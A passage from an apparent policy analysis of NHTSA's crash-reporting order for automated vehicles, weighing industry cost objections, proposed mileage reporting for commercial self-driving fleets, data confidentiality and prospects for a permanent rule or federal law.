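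The Alliance objects that carmakers must not only file reports but also check every crash they hear about to see whether it qualifies. Under the older early-warning rules, manufacturers sent NHTSA an average of about 18,000 claims and notices a year from 2018 to 2022. NHTSA's estimate doesn't appear to include time spent checking crashes that turn out not to be reportable. But even spending an hour on each claim would cost about $2.3 million a year across an industry that the Alliance credits with almost $1.5 trillion in annual economic activity.

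The Alliance also objects that nobody has assessed whether the safety benefit justifies the cost. NHTSA has not published a full analysis, but it says its contact with reporting companies contributed to seven formal investigations and prompted seven recalls between June 2025 and July 2026. Those results seem to justify spending a few million dollars a year.

Mileage reports would add little paperwork. If each of the 67 ADS companies that NHTSA expects to file reports spent two hours a month on mileage, this would add 1,608 hours a year to the current estimate, an increase of 8%. Even at seven hours a month, the total would not exceed the 5,639 hours a year that NHTSA says it saved by abolishing other paperwork. Companies operating in California already have to compile mileage for the state.

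### Would NHTSA receive too many reports?

NHTSA expects its staff to spend 6,582 hours a year reviewing reports, at a cost of $707,828. That is about three full-time jobs, or less than one at the 2025 pace of reporting, so the agency could probably handle more reports of minor crashes.

Full reports on every stall and near miss could take a lot of time, because there could be so many of them. At two hours each, reports on Waymo's 1,593 long stops during the San Francisco power cut would have taken 3,186 hours, a sixth of the estimated national reporting time for a year. A periodic spreadsheet with one line per stop would take far less time, and NHTSA could request a full report on any stop that held up an ambulance.

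### Would mileage produce misleading rankings or expose secrets?

The Alliance says the federal data are of limited use because they don't account for the number of vehicles or miles traveled. That is a good argument for collecting mileage, but the Alliance didn't recommend doing so. Without mileage, people still rank companies, using raw counts.

The worry about rankings is more serious for Level 2 systems, because rates per mile would still depend partly on the cars' data connections. VDOT's proposal avoids this problem by covering only commercial ADS fleets.

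Rivals could also use mileage data to see where a company was expanding. But Waymo already publishes its mileage in more detail than a monthly total for each city, and NHTSA could delay publication by a few months. Sensor recordings need more protection, and they were the main concern of the industry staff Sandhaus and colleagues interviewed.

Scanlon and colleagues point to the Partnership for Analytics Research in Traffic Safety as a way to handle sensitive data. Its carmakers, which account for nearly 70% of the US market, share data on driver assistance through an intermediary, the MITRE Corporation, with safeguards against identifying competitors. This can show whether a technology works across the industry, but the public can't use it to find out which company's cars have a problem.

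### A permanent rule or a new law

NHTSA could still require companies to report mileage when it turns the order into a permanent regulation. The law firm Honigman described an earlier NHTSA plan, from when the order was due to expire in April 2026, to consider requiring companies to report fleet sizes, mileage and more kinds of incidents. NHTSA intended to publish a proposal that November.

On July 31, 2026, NHTSA was still developing the proposal and referred only to writing the order's existing requirements into its regulations. The department's spring 2025 agenda had also listed the rule, according to Sidley. NHTSA withdrew a separate proposal for a national program to evaluate automated vehicles. The Alliance argues that a formal rule with public comment should govern reporting on this scale, so industry and safety advocates may agree on the procedure even though they want very different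 rules.

Congress could also require mileage reports. Teoh and colleagues found no national requirement in July 2026. The Alliance would support a national data repository if states and cities could not require separate reports, and NHTSA wants federal rules to replace what it calls an "onerous patchwork" of state ones. If federal law overrode state reporting without requiring data on mileage and failures that cause no crash, the public could lose the data that California has just begun to collect. VDOT sees a risk that if the federal government collects less, more states will set up their own systems and companies will have to report the same events in several formats.
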